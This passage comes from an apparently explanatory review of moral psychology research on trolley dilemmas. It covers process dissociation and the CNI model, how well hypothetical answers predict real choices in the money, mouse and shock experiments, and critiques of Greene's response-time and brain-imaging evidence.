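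Landy and colleagues found another reversal with a matching task, in which people typically supply the number that would make two options equally good. Participants favoured the direct killing more often in this task than when they chose between the acts or rated them. Supplying a number probably made them think more about how many people each act would save.

The numbers are easier to understand when participants judge the acts together, but people outside experiments often have to judge one act without an alternative to compare it with. Landy and colleagues suggest that people sometimes construct a moral judgement when someone asks for it. If so, each task could accurately record the judgement it produces, and participants may have no earlier ranking of the acts for either task to measure.

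### Accepting a sacrifice without utilitarian values

Some dilemmas are a poor test of utilitarian values because they do not set the greater good against a duty. In one of Greene's personal dilemmas, a young architect could push a hated boss off a building and pretend it was an accident. Utilitarians have as much reason as deontologists to condemn this. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify Greene's dilemmas. By the philosophers' classification, only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones set better overall consequences against a duty.

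The footbridge case has this structure, but people could still approve of pushing because they don't much mind hurting someone. In 2015 Kahane, Everett and colleagues reported four studies of whether people who accept sacrificing one person to save several have the impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing that utilitarianism demands. Those who accepted more of these sacrifices tended to have more psychopathic traits, give less to charity and identify less with humanity as a whole. Participants' answers to the dilemmas did not predict whether they thought people should make personal sacrifices to help distant strangers.

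Kahane and colleagues followed this in 2018 with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-item questionnaire that measures two attitudes separately. Instrumental harm is willingness to accept harming some people to help a larger number. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should care equally about everyone's wellbeing, including that of distant strangers. The two attitudes were largely independent among members of the public but closely associated among moral philosophers. A philosopher who accepts the sacrifice may therefore be applying utilitarianism, while a member of the public who gives the same answer may hold only one of these two utilitarian attitudes.

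Conway, Greene and two colleagues replied in 2018 that people can accept a sacrifice either because they care about saving lives or because they care little about causing harm, and that an ordinary score combines the two. They separated these influences using process dissociation, a method psychologists first developed for research on memory. Antisocial traits were associated with weaker resistance to harm, not with greater concern for outcomes. They also found evidence that ordinary people's acceptance of sacrifices partly reflects a moral concern to minimise harm.

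### Process dissociation

The method needs dilemmas in which a harmful act produces a better outcome overall, as in the footbridge case, and dilemmas in which a similar act does not. A researcher might ask about smothering a baby to save villagers from being murdered, and about smothering it to save them from a much smaller harm.

The model assigns each participant two probabilities. *U*, for "utilitarian", is the probability that an answer follows the consequences, accepting harm that improves the outcome and rejecting harm that does not. When an answer does not follow the consequences, *D*, for "deontological", is the probability that the participant rejects the harm anyway. This gives two equations:

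*P*(reject harm that does not improve the outcome) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

*P*(reject harm that improves the outcome) = (1 − *U*)*D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *U*. Dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*. Suppose someone rejects harm in 90% of cases where it does not improve the outcome and in 60% of cases where it does:

*U* = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

*D* = 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86

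Another person might reject harm in 60% of the cases of each kind, which gives *U* = 0 and *D* = 0.60. Both people accept 40% of the sacrifices that would save more lives, so they would get the same utilitarian score in an ordinary dilemma study, even though only the first person's answers depend on whether the harm does any good.

### The CNI model

In the footbridge case, the deontological answer is also to do nothing. A high *D* could therefore come from a moral rule against harming people or from a general reluctance to act. The CNI model, which the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed from process dissociation, separates the two by adding dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. It has three parameters:

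- *C*, sensitivity to consequences, is the probability that an answer favours acting when the benefits of acting exceed the costs and not acting when they don't.
- *N*, sensitivity to norms, is the probability that an answer follows the relevant moral norm when it does not follow the consequences.
- *I*, general preference for inaction, is the probability of choosing inaction when an answer follows neither. A value above 0.5 indicates a preference for doing nothing, and a value below 0.5 a preference for acting.

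Each story has four versions. In one story, the participant runs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a rare virus. In two versions, the participant decides whether to use a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student. In the other two, the participant decides whether to take the student out of quarantine for treatment that would save her life but risk spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other. The last column of the table shows how often a participant would choose to act if *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.40 and *I* = 0.60.

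| Proposed act | Norm | Benefits exceed costs? | Probability of choosing to act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug, deadly virus | Forbids acting | Yes | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 43% |
| Give the drug, mild virus | Forbids acting | No | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 18% |
| Send the student home, mild virus | Requires acting | Yes | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 73% |
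| Send the student home, deadly virus | Requires acting | No | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 48% |

The model has four equations and only three unknowns, so data can contradict it. If the model is right, changing the consequences should have the same effect whether the norm forbids or requires the act. Here that effect, *C*, is 25 percentage points in both cases. If the two effects differed by more than chance could explain, the model would fit the data badly. Gawronski and Ng report that it has fitted adequately in all but a few studies.

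The CNI model also separates sensitivity to norms (*N*) from a general preference for inaction (*I*), which process dissociation combines in *D*. Using only the two versions about the drug, process dissociation would give this participant *U* = 0.25 and *D* = 0.57 / 0.75 = 0.76. In terms of the CNI model, *D* = *N* + (1 − *N*)*I*. Someone with no sensitivity to norms and a preference for inaction of 0.76 would get the same *D*, although it would be odd to call them "deontological".

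Separating norms from inaction helps explain the confusing results about question wording. Gawronski and Ng combined the studies that compared moral judgements with statements about what participants would do. When participants said what they would do, they were less sensitive to norms (*r* = −0.15) and had a stronger preference for inaction (*r* = 0.22), with no detectable difference in sensitivity to consequences. In the footbridge case, weaker sensitivity to norms makes people more likely to push, while a stronger preference for inaction makes them less likely to. The net effect could depend on the dilemma, so asking "Would you…?" might reduce acceptance of the sacrifice in one study and increase it in another.

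People with psychopathic traits look more utilitarian in ordinary dilemma studies. But in the studies that Gawronski and Ng combined, they were less sensitive to both consequences and norms, and less inclined towards inaction. Their willingness to sacrifice someone is therefore poor evidence that they care more about the greater good.

The CNI results don't fully support either side of the dispute between Kahane and Conway. People who consider it important to be a moral person are more sensitive to both consequences and norms, which fits Conway's claim that moral concern can lead people to accept sacrifices. But neither part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, instrumental harm or impartial beneficence, reliably predicts sensitivity to consequences. People who score high on either part are less inclined towards inaction, but only those who score high on instrumental harm are also less sensitive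 to norms. So accepting a sacrifice can reflect concern for outcomes without showing a commitment to impartial beneficence.

The two classic trolley cases also measure slightly different things. In data from 702 Polish participants, *C* predicted approval of the sacrifice more strongly in the switch case, while *N* predicted disapproval more strongly in the footbridge case. A preference for inaction predicted disapproval only in the footbridge case. Averaging the answers to the two cases into one "utilitarian" score therefore combines different mixtures of influences.

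### How far to trust the three numbers

In the model, consequences come first, then norms, then inaction. This order is arbitrary, because putting norms first fits any set of answers just as well as putting consequences first. With norms first, the answers in the table give *N* = 0.30 and *C* = 0.36 instead of *N* = 0.40 and *C* = 0.25, so the participant now seems more sensitive to consequences than to norms. Researchers should therefore not use the model to say whether norms or consequences matter more to someone.

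Comparisons between groups seem safer. Gawronski and Ng say that all the results of the original CNI article held when researchers put norms first. Another method, the CAN algorithm, avoids the problem by measuring how much the frequency of action changes with the consequences and with the norm. For the participant in the table, it gives 0.25 for consequences and 0.30 for norms.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin raise a different objection, about the two versions in which norms and consequences agree. They call answers that go against both "perverse". Gawronski and Ng dislike the word, since people may have reasons that the researchers did not consider, but they accept that the model cannot estimate *I* without such answers. If the model fits exactly, its equations make *I* the share of these answers that favour inaction. The participant in the table goes against both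 norms and consequences by giving the drug for a mild virus 18% of the time and by keeping the student in quarantine with a mild virus 27% of the time, so *I* = 0.27 / (0.18 + 0.27) = 0.60.

People may give few such answers, and some of those may be slips, which probably helps to explain why *I* is much less stable than the other two parameters. When the same people took the test a month apart, the correlation was 0.81 for *C*, 0.84 for *N* and only 0.41 for *I*. The figures for *C* and *N* are higher than the average of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for single dilemmas after about a week, as expected from a test that combines many answers.

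The model also assumes that a norm has as much influence when it requires an act as when it forbids one. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer tested this by letting participants skip dilemmas, and found that norms requiring action had more influence. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, partly because norms and consequences conflicted in 74% of the skipped dilemmas. The test requires that option, so the assumption remains uncertain.

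### Three assumptions behind the labels

In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, the psychologists Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen argue that anyone who infers a kind of reasoning from an answer to a dilemma has to assume three things:

1. Exclusivity: participants use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, and never guess or think in some other way.
2. Prescription: each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer.
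3. Infallibility: people never make a mistake when they apply their reasoning.

Answers to a single dilemma cannot show how participants reasoned. If half of them would divert the trolley, the usual interpretation is that half reasoned as utilitarians and half as deontologists. But the same split could occur if everyone guessed, or if everyone reasoned as a utilitarian and half made a mistake.

Quinlan and Cohen argue that process dissociation and the CNI model keep all three assumptions, although the CNI model allows three influences instead of two. They are right that neither model allows for mistakes. If the participant in the table had the same values as before but pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, the estimates would fall from 0.25 to 0.20 for *C*, from 0.40 to 0.30 for *N* and from 0.60 to 0.56 for *I*. A researcher comparing a careful group with a careless one could therefore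 mistake a difference in care for a difference in morality.

But the models can separate some of the possibilities that a single dilemma leaves open. People who guess would act about half the time in all four versions of a CNI story, which gives *C* = 0, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.5. If half of a group always followed the consequences and the other half always followed the norm, they would also divide evenly when the two conflict, but they would all agree when both favor the same choice.

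How serious the objection is depends on what researchers want the parameters to show. Gawronski and Ng say that the CNI parameters describe patterns of answers, not the thinking behind them. People's answers can fit a rule they never think of. On this reading, prescription just defines what counts as following the consequences, and exclusivity is unnecessary. Someone who asks what a brave person would do may still give answers that depend on the consequences, and *C* would correctly record that. Process dissociation can be read in the same modest way, although the names "utilitarian" and "deontological" suggest a stronger reading.

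The objection therefore shows that a high *U* or *C* does not prove utilitarian reasoning, but it does not refute either model as a description of which features of a case affect the answers. What we can learn from the models about moral intuitions is limited, because a person could become sensitive to norms through a gut reaction, an uninferred belief or years of studying Kant, and the value of *N* could be the same.

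Cheung and colleagues try to measure the thinking behind people's answers more directly by asking them about it. After deciding what to do in a dilemma, participants answer 12 questions on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they relied on rules and how carefully they weighed the pros and cons. Reliance on rules and reliance on costs and benefits were separate dimensions, so a person can use both or neither. The same was true of intuition and deliberation. This counts against assuming that every answer reflects one and not the other. But people can report only what they notice, and a questionnaire about rules would probably miss the distinction between means and side effects, which many people follow but can't state.

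### Answers from web panels

All these measures depend on participants reading the question. O'Hara and colleagues recruited 845 people and removed 105, nearly all because they stopped early. Response times suggested that up to 100 of the remaining 740 had rushed, but leaving them out did not change the results.

Random answers are unlikely to create the usual difference between the switch and footbridge cases, because they pull both percentages towards 50%. In the study by Chandler and colleagues, panel members who passed the vocabulary test accepted the sacrifice 89% of the time in the switch case and 31% in the footbridge case. If a quarter of them had answered at random, the figures would have been about 79% and 36%. The actual figures for the group that failed were 80% and 38%. Inattention could therefore explain most of the difference between the two groups, though people who struggle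 with English vocabulary may also have misunderstood the stories.

Carelessness is more dangerous in studies of personality, where it can create a correlation. Suppose that 90 of 100 participants are attentive. Of these, 10% score high on psychopathy, and 30% approve of pushing, regardless of their psychopathy score. The other ten answer at random, so half of them score high and half approve of pushing. Approval would then be about 37% among the high scorers and 31% among everyone else. Researchers would find that psychopathic people were more utilitarian, but the careless participants would account for the whole difference. Attention checks help only if they catch most of the careless participants.

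Participants' familiarity with the dilemmas is a separate problem, and attention checks cannot solve it. Most of the Mechanical Turk workers Chandler and colleagues recruited had already seen the trolley dilemma. An experienced worker may read carefully and then repeat an old answer, or compare the case with others from earlier surveys. That answer may express a considered view, but it is weak evidence of how people respond to the case when they first read it. The CNI stories are less famous, but Gawronski and Ng recommend a set of only 11, and researchers had used the model in 67 studies by the time of their review. Many of those studies recruited from Mechanical Turk or Prolific, another large online panel, so regular participants may become as familiar with the story of the infected student as they are with the footbridge dilemma.

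## Whether hypothetical answers match real choices

Researchers can't stage the footbridge case, but they can set up decisions in which participants believe that somebody will lose money, miss a meal or get an electric shock. They can then check whether as many people make the sacrifice as say they would, and whether the people who say they would are the ones who do. The totals can match even when individual predictions are wrong. For example, if 80 out of 100 people predict that they will press a button and 80 press it, the 20 who refuse could all have predicted that they would press.

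### Hurting someone for money

In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), each participant received £20 and made 20 decisions about a second volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers. On each turn, the participant could pay £1 to prevent a painful shock to the volunteer, pay less to weaken it, or pay nothing and leave it at full strength. Participants watched the volunteer's hand on a video they believed was live. At the end, they could multiply the money they had left by up to ten.

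The 20 people who did this kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a description of the experiment, said they would keep an average of £1.53, and only 7% expected to keep anything. The researchers also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% thought that participants would inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

The gap is very large, but the harm in this experiment benefits only the person who allows it. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to temptation, whereas a trolley problem tests how they weigh one victim against several. The imagined version also had very little detail. It had one question about the whole £20, while the real version had 20 separate decisions with a video after each. When FeldmanHall and colleagues added more context in a second study, people's imagined choices moved closer to the real behaviour.

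FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2012), in *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, later had 14 people in a scanner do both the real task and an imagined one with the same 20 turns. They kept £15.77 in the real task and £14.45 in the imagined one. Some may have tried to be consistent, which would narrow the gap. Still, a difference of £1.32 instead of £11 suggests that the bare description caused much of the first result.

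### Losing a prize or a meal

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, gave people a choice more like the switch case. They ran a computer quiz for groups of 35 to 40 people and stopped it once six players had each earned £10. Some of the other participants then read that five of the six were about to lose their winnings, and that pressing a button would take the sixth player's winnings instead. The researchers carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random.

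Of the 58 people with a button, 78% pressed it. When they rated how right or wrong pressing was, from 1 (definitely wrong) to 9 (definitely right), their average was 4.22, on the "wrong" side of the midpoint. Gold and colleagues suggest that many of them showed weakness of will, or that having the power to decide changes what people think they should do. But the average includes the people who refused. If they had all given the lowest rating, the people who pressed would have averaged about 5.1, just on the "right" side. The figures suggest that some people acted against their moral judgement, but don't show how many.

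Other participants had no button and only judged what someone else should do. About 57% of those who took a side said the person should press the button, so people were more willing to press it themselves than to say someone else should.

*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes another experiment, which used real meals. Participants saw photographs and short biographies of children in a Ugandan orphanage and could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a donated meal. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) report that 80% of British participants and 49% of Chinese participants clicked it. Among people who only imagined the task, 91% of the British and 73% of the Chinese said they would.

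Here real choices were less utilitarian than imagined ones. But the researchers had also asked about an ordinary trolley case, and fewer people said they would act in it than actually acted to save the meals. Real behaviour can therefore look more or less utilitarian depending on which imagined case researchers compare it with.

### Five mice or one

In the best-known comparison, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students first rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten written dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory at Ghent University, where each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice in it and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send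 the shock to the single mouse.

The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

| | Imagined mice | Real mice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83 | 192 |
| Did not press | 34% | 16% |
| Odds ratio for earlier ratings | 2.14 | 1.35 |
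| 95% confidence interval, approximate | 1.1 to 4.3 | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of pressing are multiplied for each one-point rise in a student's average rating of the sacrifices. A ratio of 1 would mean no connection. The intervals were calculated from the published odds ratios and test statistics.

Students were about half as likely to refuse when the mice were real as when they were imaginary. Their earlier ratings of written sacrifices predicted what they said they would do to imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did to real ones. Psychopathic traits, empathy and enjoyment of difficult thinking did not significantly predict the real choice either, although students with stronger psychopathic traits had approved of more sacrifices on paper. Students who had approved more strongly of the written sacrifices felt less doubt and discomfort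 about the real decision. Among students who pressed the button, those with higher approval ratings pressed it sooner.

It is unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. Only 12 said they had been certain that no shock would come, but the average student was 55% sure of it. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because students answered during a debriefing that also revealed the shock was fake. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. Students also reported a lot of discomfort, averaging 5.34 out of 7, but Colman and colleagues reply that discomfort is poor evidence of belief, particularly when so many people have heard of Stanley Milgram's experiments, which also used fake shocks.

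### The dispute over the mouse study

A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant (*p* = 0.32). The confidence interval for the real mice is wide enough to include both no connection and an odds ratio of 2.14, the value for the imaginary mice.

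In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that they had too few participants to compare the two connections, but maintain that the real experiment on its own had a 97% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14. That looks too high, because the published result for real mice implies a standard error of about 0.36 on the log odds ratio, which would make the chance closer to 55%. Although 192 students took part in the real experiment, only about 30 refused to press, roughly as many as in the much smaller imagined group. With so few refusers, it is hard to learn what distinguishes them from the students who pressed.

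The groups also differed in timing. Students in the imagined group read about the mice just after rating ten similar dilemmas, so a wish to be consistent could have strengthened the connection between their ratings and their answers about the mice. The others had a week or two to forget their ratings.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) object to the way Bostyn and colleagues used the ratings. The students had rated both making the sacrifice and refusing it, and Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure which option each student preferred. This difference predicted the real choice with an odds ratio of 1.56 (*p* = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction loses information, because a student who thinks both options fine gets the same score as one who thinks both terrible. They also warn against relying on marginally significant results. Neither analysis justifies much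 confidence, and Plunkett and Greene claim only that the data provide no evidence that the ratings and real choices are unrelated.

Even a good measure of someone's moral outlook would struggle to predict a single button press. Suppose that the true correlation between students' attitudes to sacrifice and their tendency to press were 0.30. The ten ratings had a reliability of 0.86, and a single decision might have one of about 0.66, the week-to-week correlation that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for individual dilemmas. Measurement error would then reduce the correlation to:

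0.30 × √(0.86 × 0.66) = 0.23

Because 84% of students pressed, recording only whether they did would reduce the correlation by about another third, to 0.15. A correlation that weak is easy to miss with 192 people. It could still matter over a lifetime of decisions, just as a slightly better batter gets more hits over a season despite being only slightly more likely to get a hit in any one at-bat. Researchers could test this by giving each person many real choices, but the mouse experiment gave each person only one.

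### Shocking human volunteers

Bostyn and a larger team then replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) reports two studies with 794 participants. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that participants answered written dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later, where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third person, looked them in the eye and pressed a button on their shoulder.

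This time, answers to the written dilemmas did predict real choices. The paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of the mouse study, that hypothetical answers are unrelated to behaviour. The larger sample may have revealed a connection that the first study missed, or people's views about sacrificing humans may predict their treatment of humans better than their treatment of mice. The researchers also varied how close participants were to the volunteers in one study and the volunteers' gender in the other. Neither had a significant effect.

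Participants watched the volunteers receive the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. Two thirds of people can make the same choice twice even when their decisions are unrelated. If 79% of people chose the more popular option each time and their two decisions were unrelated, we would expect 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 33%, to switch.

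### Answers from four or five years earlier

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists, Dickinson (2026) tested whether hypothetical answers could predict real choices years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered six written trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. He showed them 15 pictures of a trolley heading towards bags of money, with up to five bags on each track. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley would destroy the bags it hit. Participants knew that a randomly chosen decision would determine who got paid.

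Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they minimised the loss in every case where the two tracks differed. Those who had met this standard in the old dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to meet it with real money, a statistically significant difference. But the measure included cases in which one track was empty. Sending a trolley down an empty track sacrifices no one, so a person who fails to do it may be careless rather than deontological. Part of the 13 points could therefore come from people who were careful both times. Dickinson adjusted for performance on a short test of reflective thinking, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this influence.

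When he counted only cases with something to lose on both tracks, the difference was 7 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance even on a test that considered only differences in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.058). There was also little variation to predict, since about 87% of participants minimised the loss in all six of these cases. The study is encouraging evidence that people's answers have some lasting connection with what they do, but weaker evidence about real sacrifices. One dollar is also a small stake, and destroying a stranger's bonus is very different from hurting someone in the same room.

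### Virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers put participants in a trolley dilemma without endangering anybody. Bostyn and colleagues cite experiments by Francis and colleagues in 2016 and Patil and colleagues in 2014 in which people sacrificed one person to save several more often in virtual reality than in written versions. *Simulating Moral Actions* (Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, 2017) used the method to study personal force, which is otherwise difficult to test because it would be unethical to let participants push a man off a real bridge.

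The greater willingness to act fits the mouse study, but both results conflict with the one about orphans' meals. Participants in virtual reality can see the victims and hear the train, but they know that taking off the headset will end the emergency, and some may treat it as a game. If researchers compare a virtual action with a written question about what is acceptable, they also change the question, which can affect answers by itself. Virtual reality can therefore help show whether vividness matters, but not what people would do if someone could really die.

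### What a mismatch would show

Suppose a student says that it is right to shock one mouse to spare five, but doesn't press the button when given the choice. He may have been mistaken about what he would do. He may also have reported his moral judgement correctly and failed to act on it, or changed his mind when he saw the mice. His behaviour is consistent with all three explanations, so it is not a direct test of whether his answer expressed his moral judgement.

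Whether hypothetical answers are valid depends on what researchers use them for. If they want to predict conduct, they have to compare the answers with conduct, and the evidence so far supports at most a modest connection between a person's answer and any one choice. The experiment with shocks for money also shows how badly people can predict their own behaviour when they have something to gain. But the people who said they would give up the £20 may have been right about what they ought to do.

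To learn how people would judge a real situation, researchers have to ask them while they are in it. Colman and colleagues point out that Bostyn and colleagues never asked the students whether shocking the single mouse was morally appropriate. Gold and colleagues did ask for judgements during their quiz, and compared them with the answers of 1,215 people who, in separate groups, had read about a similar game show, a runaway train or both sizes of prize. With a £10 prize, readers were somewhat more likely to say that an audience member should press the button than that a contestant should. Observers of the real quiz leaned the other way. Both differences were close to the threshold of statistical significance, so they are only weak evidence that real situations change people's judgements.

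A feature of a dilemma can also change people's moral judgements without detectably changing their actions. In a 2015 version of the experiment with orphans' meals, participants could save five meals either by clicking a switch or by dragging one child's photograph into the path of the threat. Colman and colleagues report that significantly more people judged the switch permissible, as in ordinary trolley studies, but found no significant difference in how many people acted. People who rated the act as more right were still more likely to do it, so moral judgement seems to have influenced what people did without fully determining it.

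Plunkett and Greene think it is a mistake to expect dilemmas to predict individuals' behaviour at all. They compare the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which reveals something about how everyone sees but doesn't show who has good eyesight. On this view, the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases would be informative even if everybody gave the same pair of answers. This is a good defence of experiments that compare cases, but it doesn't justify using the answers to label individuals as utilitarian or show that the contrast would hold in real life.

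### Fairness, company and luck

A third use of dilemmas is to find out what people value, and here participants' explanations are more revealing than their choices. In the studies with human volunteers, people who switched the second time mostly wanted to spread the shocks fairly. Their reasoning is easy to follow from the number of shocks that each volunteer would receive over the two rounds:

| First choice | Second choice | Each of the pair | Person alone | Total |
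|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Redirect | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Redirect | Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Changing one's choice in the second round, in either direction, gives everyone exactly one shock. For someone who redirected the first time, this means one more shock in total than redirecting again. The usual scoring would call that person utilitarian in the first round and deontological in the second, though they may have cared about both the total and its distribution throughout. This also differs from people answering the same question differently a week later, because by the second round some volunteers had already been shocked and others hadn't.

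Other participants thought that pain is easier to bear in company. One said that the pair "have each other" and that the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. If being shocked beside someone else is less than half as bad as being shocked alone, leaving the pair to be shocked causes less total suffering. A participant who believed this could choose not to intervene for purely utilitarian reasons, but a researcher would score the choice as deontological.

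Some people did not want to decide who would suffer. One said that fate had determined the seating, and that they "did not want to be responsible for who was the victim". This might count as a preference for inaction in the CNI model, but the model has no separate measure for fairness over time or for the comfort of company. Standard dilemmas give participants little reason to consider either, because the victims have no history and usually die immediately. Researchers could add such details to written cases and ask participants for their reasons, without giving anyone a shock.

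## Whether brain and timing data show two competing processes

People can often explain that they chose an option because it seemed fair, but they can't report a mental process they don't notice. Greene's case against deontological intuitions depends on such processes. He holds that emotion drives most refusals to push the stranger, that controlled reasoning drives most decisions to push him, and that the two compete. He looked for evidence in how long people take to answer and which parts of their brains become more active.

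### How pooling created a delay

In the second of Greene's 2001 experiments, participants took an average of 6.8 seconds to accept a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one. His team interpreted the extra time as a sign that people who accept have to overcome an emotional response. Berker objects that these averages pool the answers to all the personal dilemmas, which had little in common. Some were difficult, like the footbridge case, but others were hardly dilemmas. These included the one about the architect and the hated boss, and one about a husband who could hire a man to rape his wife so that he could comfort her and regain her affection. Almost everyone quickly rejected those proposals.

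Pooling can create a difference. Suppose that 100 people answer a hard dilemma and an easy one. They all take 7 seconds over the hard one and 4 seconds over the easy one, whichever answer they give.

| Dilemma | People who accept | Their average time | People who reject | Their average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 7.0 s | 60 | 7.0 s |
| Easy | 2 | 4.0 s | 98 | 4.0 s |
| Both, pooled | 42 | 6.9 s | 158 | 5.1 s |

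The pooled average for acceptances is (40 × 7 + 2 × 4) / 42 = 6.9 seconds, and for rejections it is (60 × 7 + 98 × 4) / 158 = 5.1 seconds. This gap resembles the one Greene's team reported, but it appears because nearly all the acceptances come from the slow dilemma. Accepting took no longer than rejecting in either dilemma. Berker proposes calculating the difference within each dilemma and then averaging those differences, which here gives zero.

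In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) re-examined the original data. When they excluded dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had accepted the harm, the predicted pattern disappeared. People took longer to respond to personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, but they were not especially slow to accept a personal harm.

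Greene (2009) conceded that McGuire and colleagues had "convincingly overturned" his team's interpretation of the response times. He argued that later behavioural experiments, scans and studies of patients still supported his theory. He also stopped relying on the contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and instead compared utilitarian with deontological answers to hard personal dilemmas. That is a more sensible test, since nobody has to choose between a duty and the greater good in the architect's case. But it means the 2001 response times are no longer part of the argument.

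Other response times only partly fit the theory. Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) found that people were slower to accept personal harms than to reject them, as Greene had predicted. But people were slowest when they refused in impersonal dilemmas, where, on Greene's theory, they should have had only a weak emotional response and no reason to hesitate before following it.

Even a real delay would be hard to interpret, because processes can compete in several ways. Suppose that an emotional response is ready after 2 seconds and a judgement about harms and benefits after 6. If people answered as soon as either was ready, they would all give the emotional answer. If they waited for both, even refusals would take at least 6 seconds. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen argue along these lines that Greene's team never derived their prediction from a definite model. The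 prediction does follow from a model in which some people stop at their first reaction while others go on to reason and overrule it. But under that model, the people who stop should be unaware of any conflict, and later experiments suggest that they are aware of it.

### Activity in regions with many functions

The scans raise the problem of reverse inference, the step from activity in a brain region to a mental process. How far activity supports a claim about emotion depends on how often the region is active without emotion. By Bayes' theorem:

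*P*(emotion | activity) = *P*(activity | emotion) × *P*(emotion) / *P*(activity)

Suppose that, before seeing the scan, a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a set of dilemmas provokes emotion. The table compares two invented brain regions.

| | Specialised region | Region with many functions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of activity if the dilemmas provoke emotion | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of activity if they don't | 10% | 60% |
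| Chance of emotion, given activity | 89% | 57% |

Both regions usually respond to emotion, but activity in the second one barely changes what the researcher should believe.

The regions that Greene's team first linked to emotion, which are the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, all belong to what neuroscientists now call the default mode network. This network is active when people let their minds wander, remember the past or imagine the future. One study that Quinlan and Cohen cite found that the network's activity during a memory task depended on how much detail people had in mind, not on the emotional tone of their thoughts. The activity that Greene's team saw may therefore reflect that people picture pushing a man more vividly than throwing a switch. Because the three regions tend to become active together, activity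 in all of them is not much stronger evidence of emotion than activity in one.

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which Greene linked to utilitarian reasoning, is no more specialised, since people use it for working memory and many kinds of decision. Someone might need it to compare five deaths with one, but also to apply a rule against killing or to work out whether a body could stop a trolley. The anterior cingulate, which Greene's team treated as detecting conflict, may instead detect errors. The team set that possibility aside on the grounds that answers to dilemmas can't be called errors. Quinlan and Cohen reply that people can still make mistakes by their own standards, for example in working out which option is best for everyone.

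Klein wrote in 2011 that if the brain regions have no specific connection with emotion or reasoning, the scans are "an extremely weak test of the dual-track hypothesis". Greene has since accepted part of this objection. He now thinks that the default mode network responds to personal dilemmas because people are imagining the scene, and that its activity is not itself an emotional response.

Better evidence comes from the amygdala, a brain structure important for emotional learning. Shenhav and Greene (2014) found that its activity matched people's reports of how they felt about harmful acts, and predicted deontological judgements. Inferring emotion from brain activity is safer here because the reports gave the researchers a separate measure of it.

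The 2001 scans also compared types of dilemma, not types of answer. To draw conclusions about answers, Greene's team had to assume that personal dilemmas are the ones that produce deontological judgements. Berker gives a counterexample from Frances Kamm, in which five people are sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. A bystander can save them by pushing the tray round, but the tray will hit and kill someone else. This case meets the team's conditions for a personal dilemma, yet Kamm thinks pushing the tray is permissible.

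### Deontological judgements and "cognitive" regions

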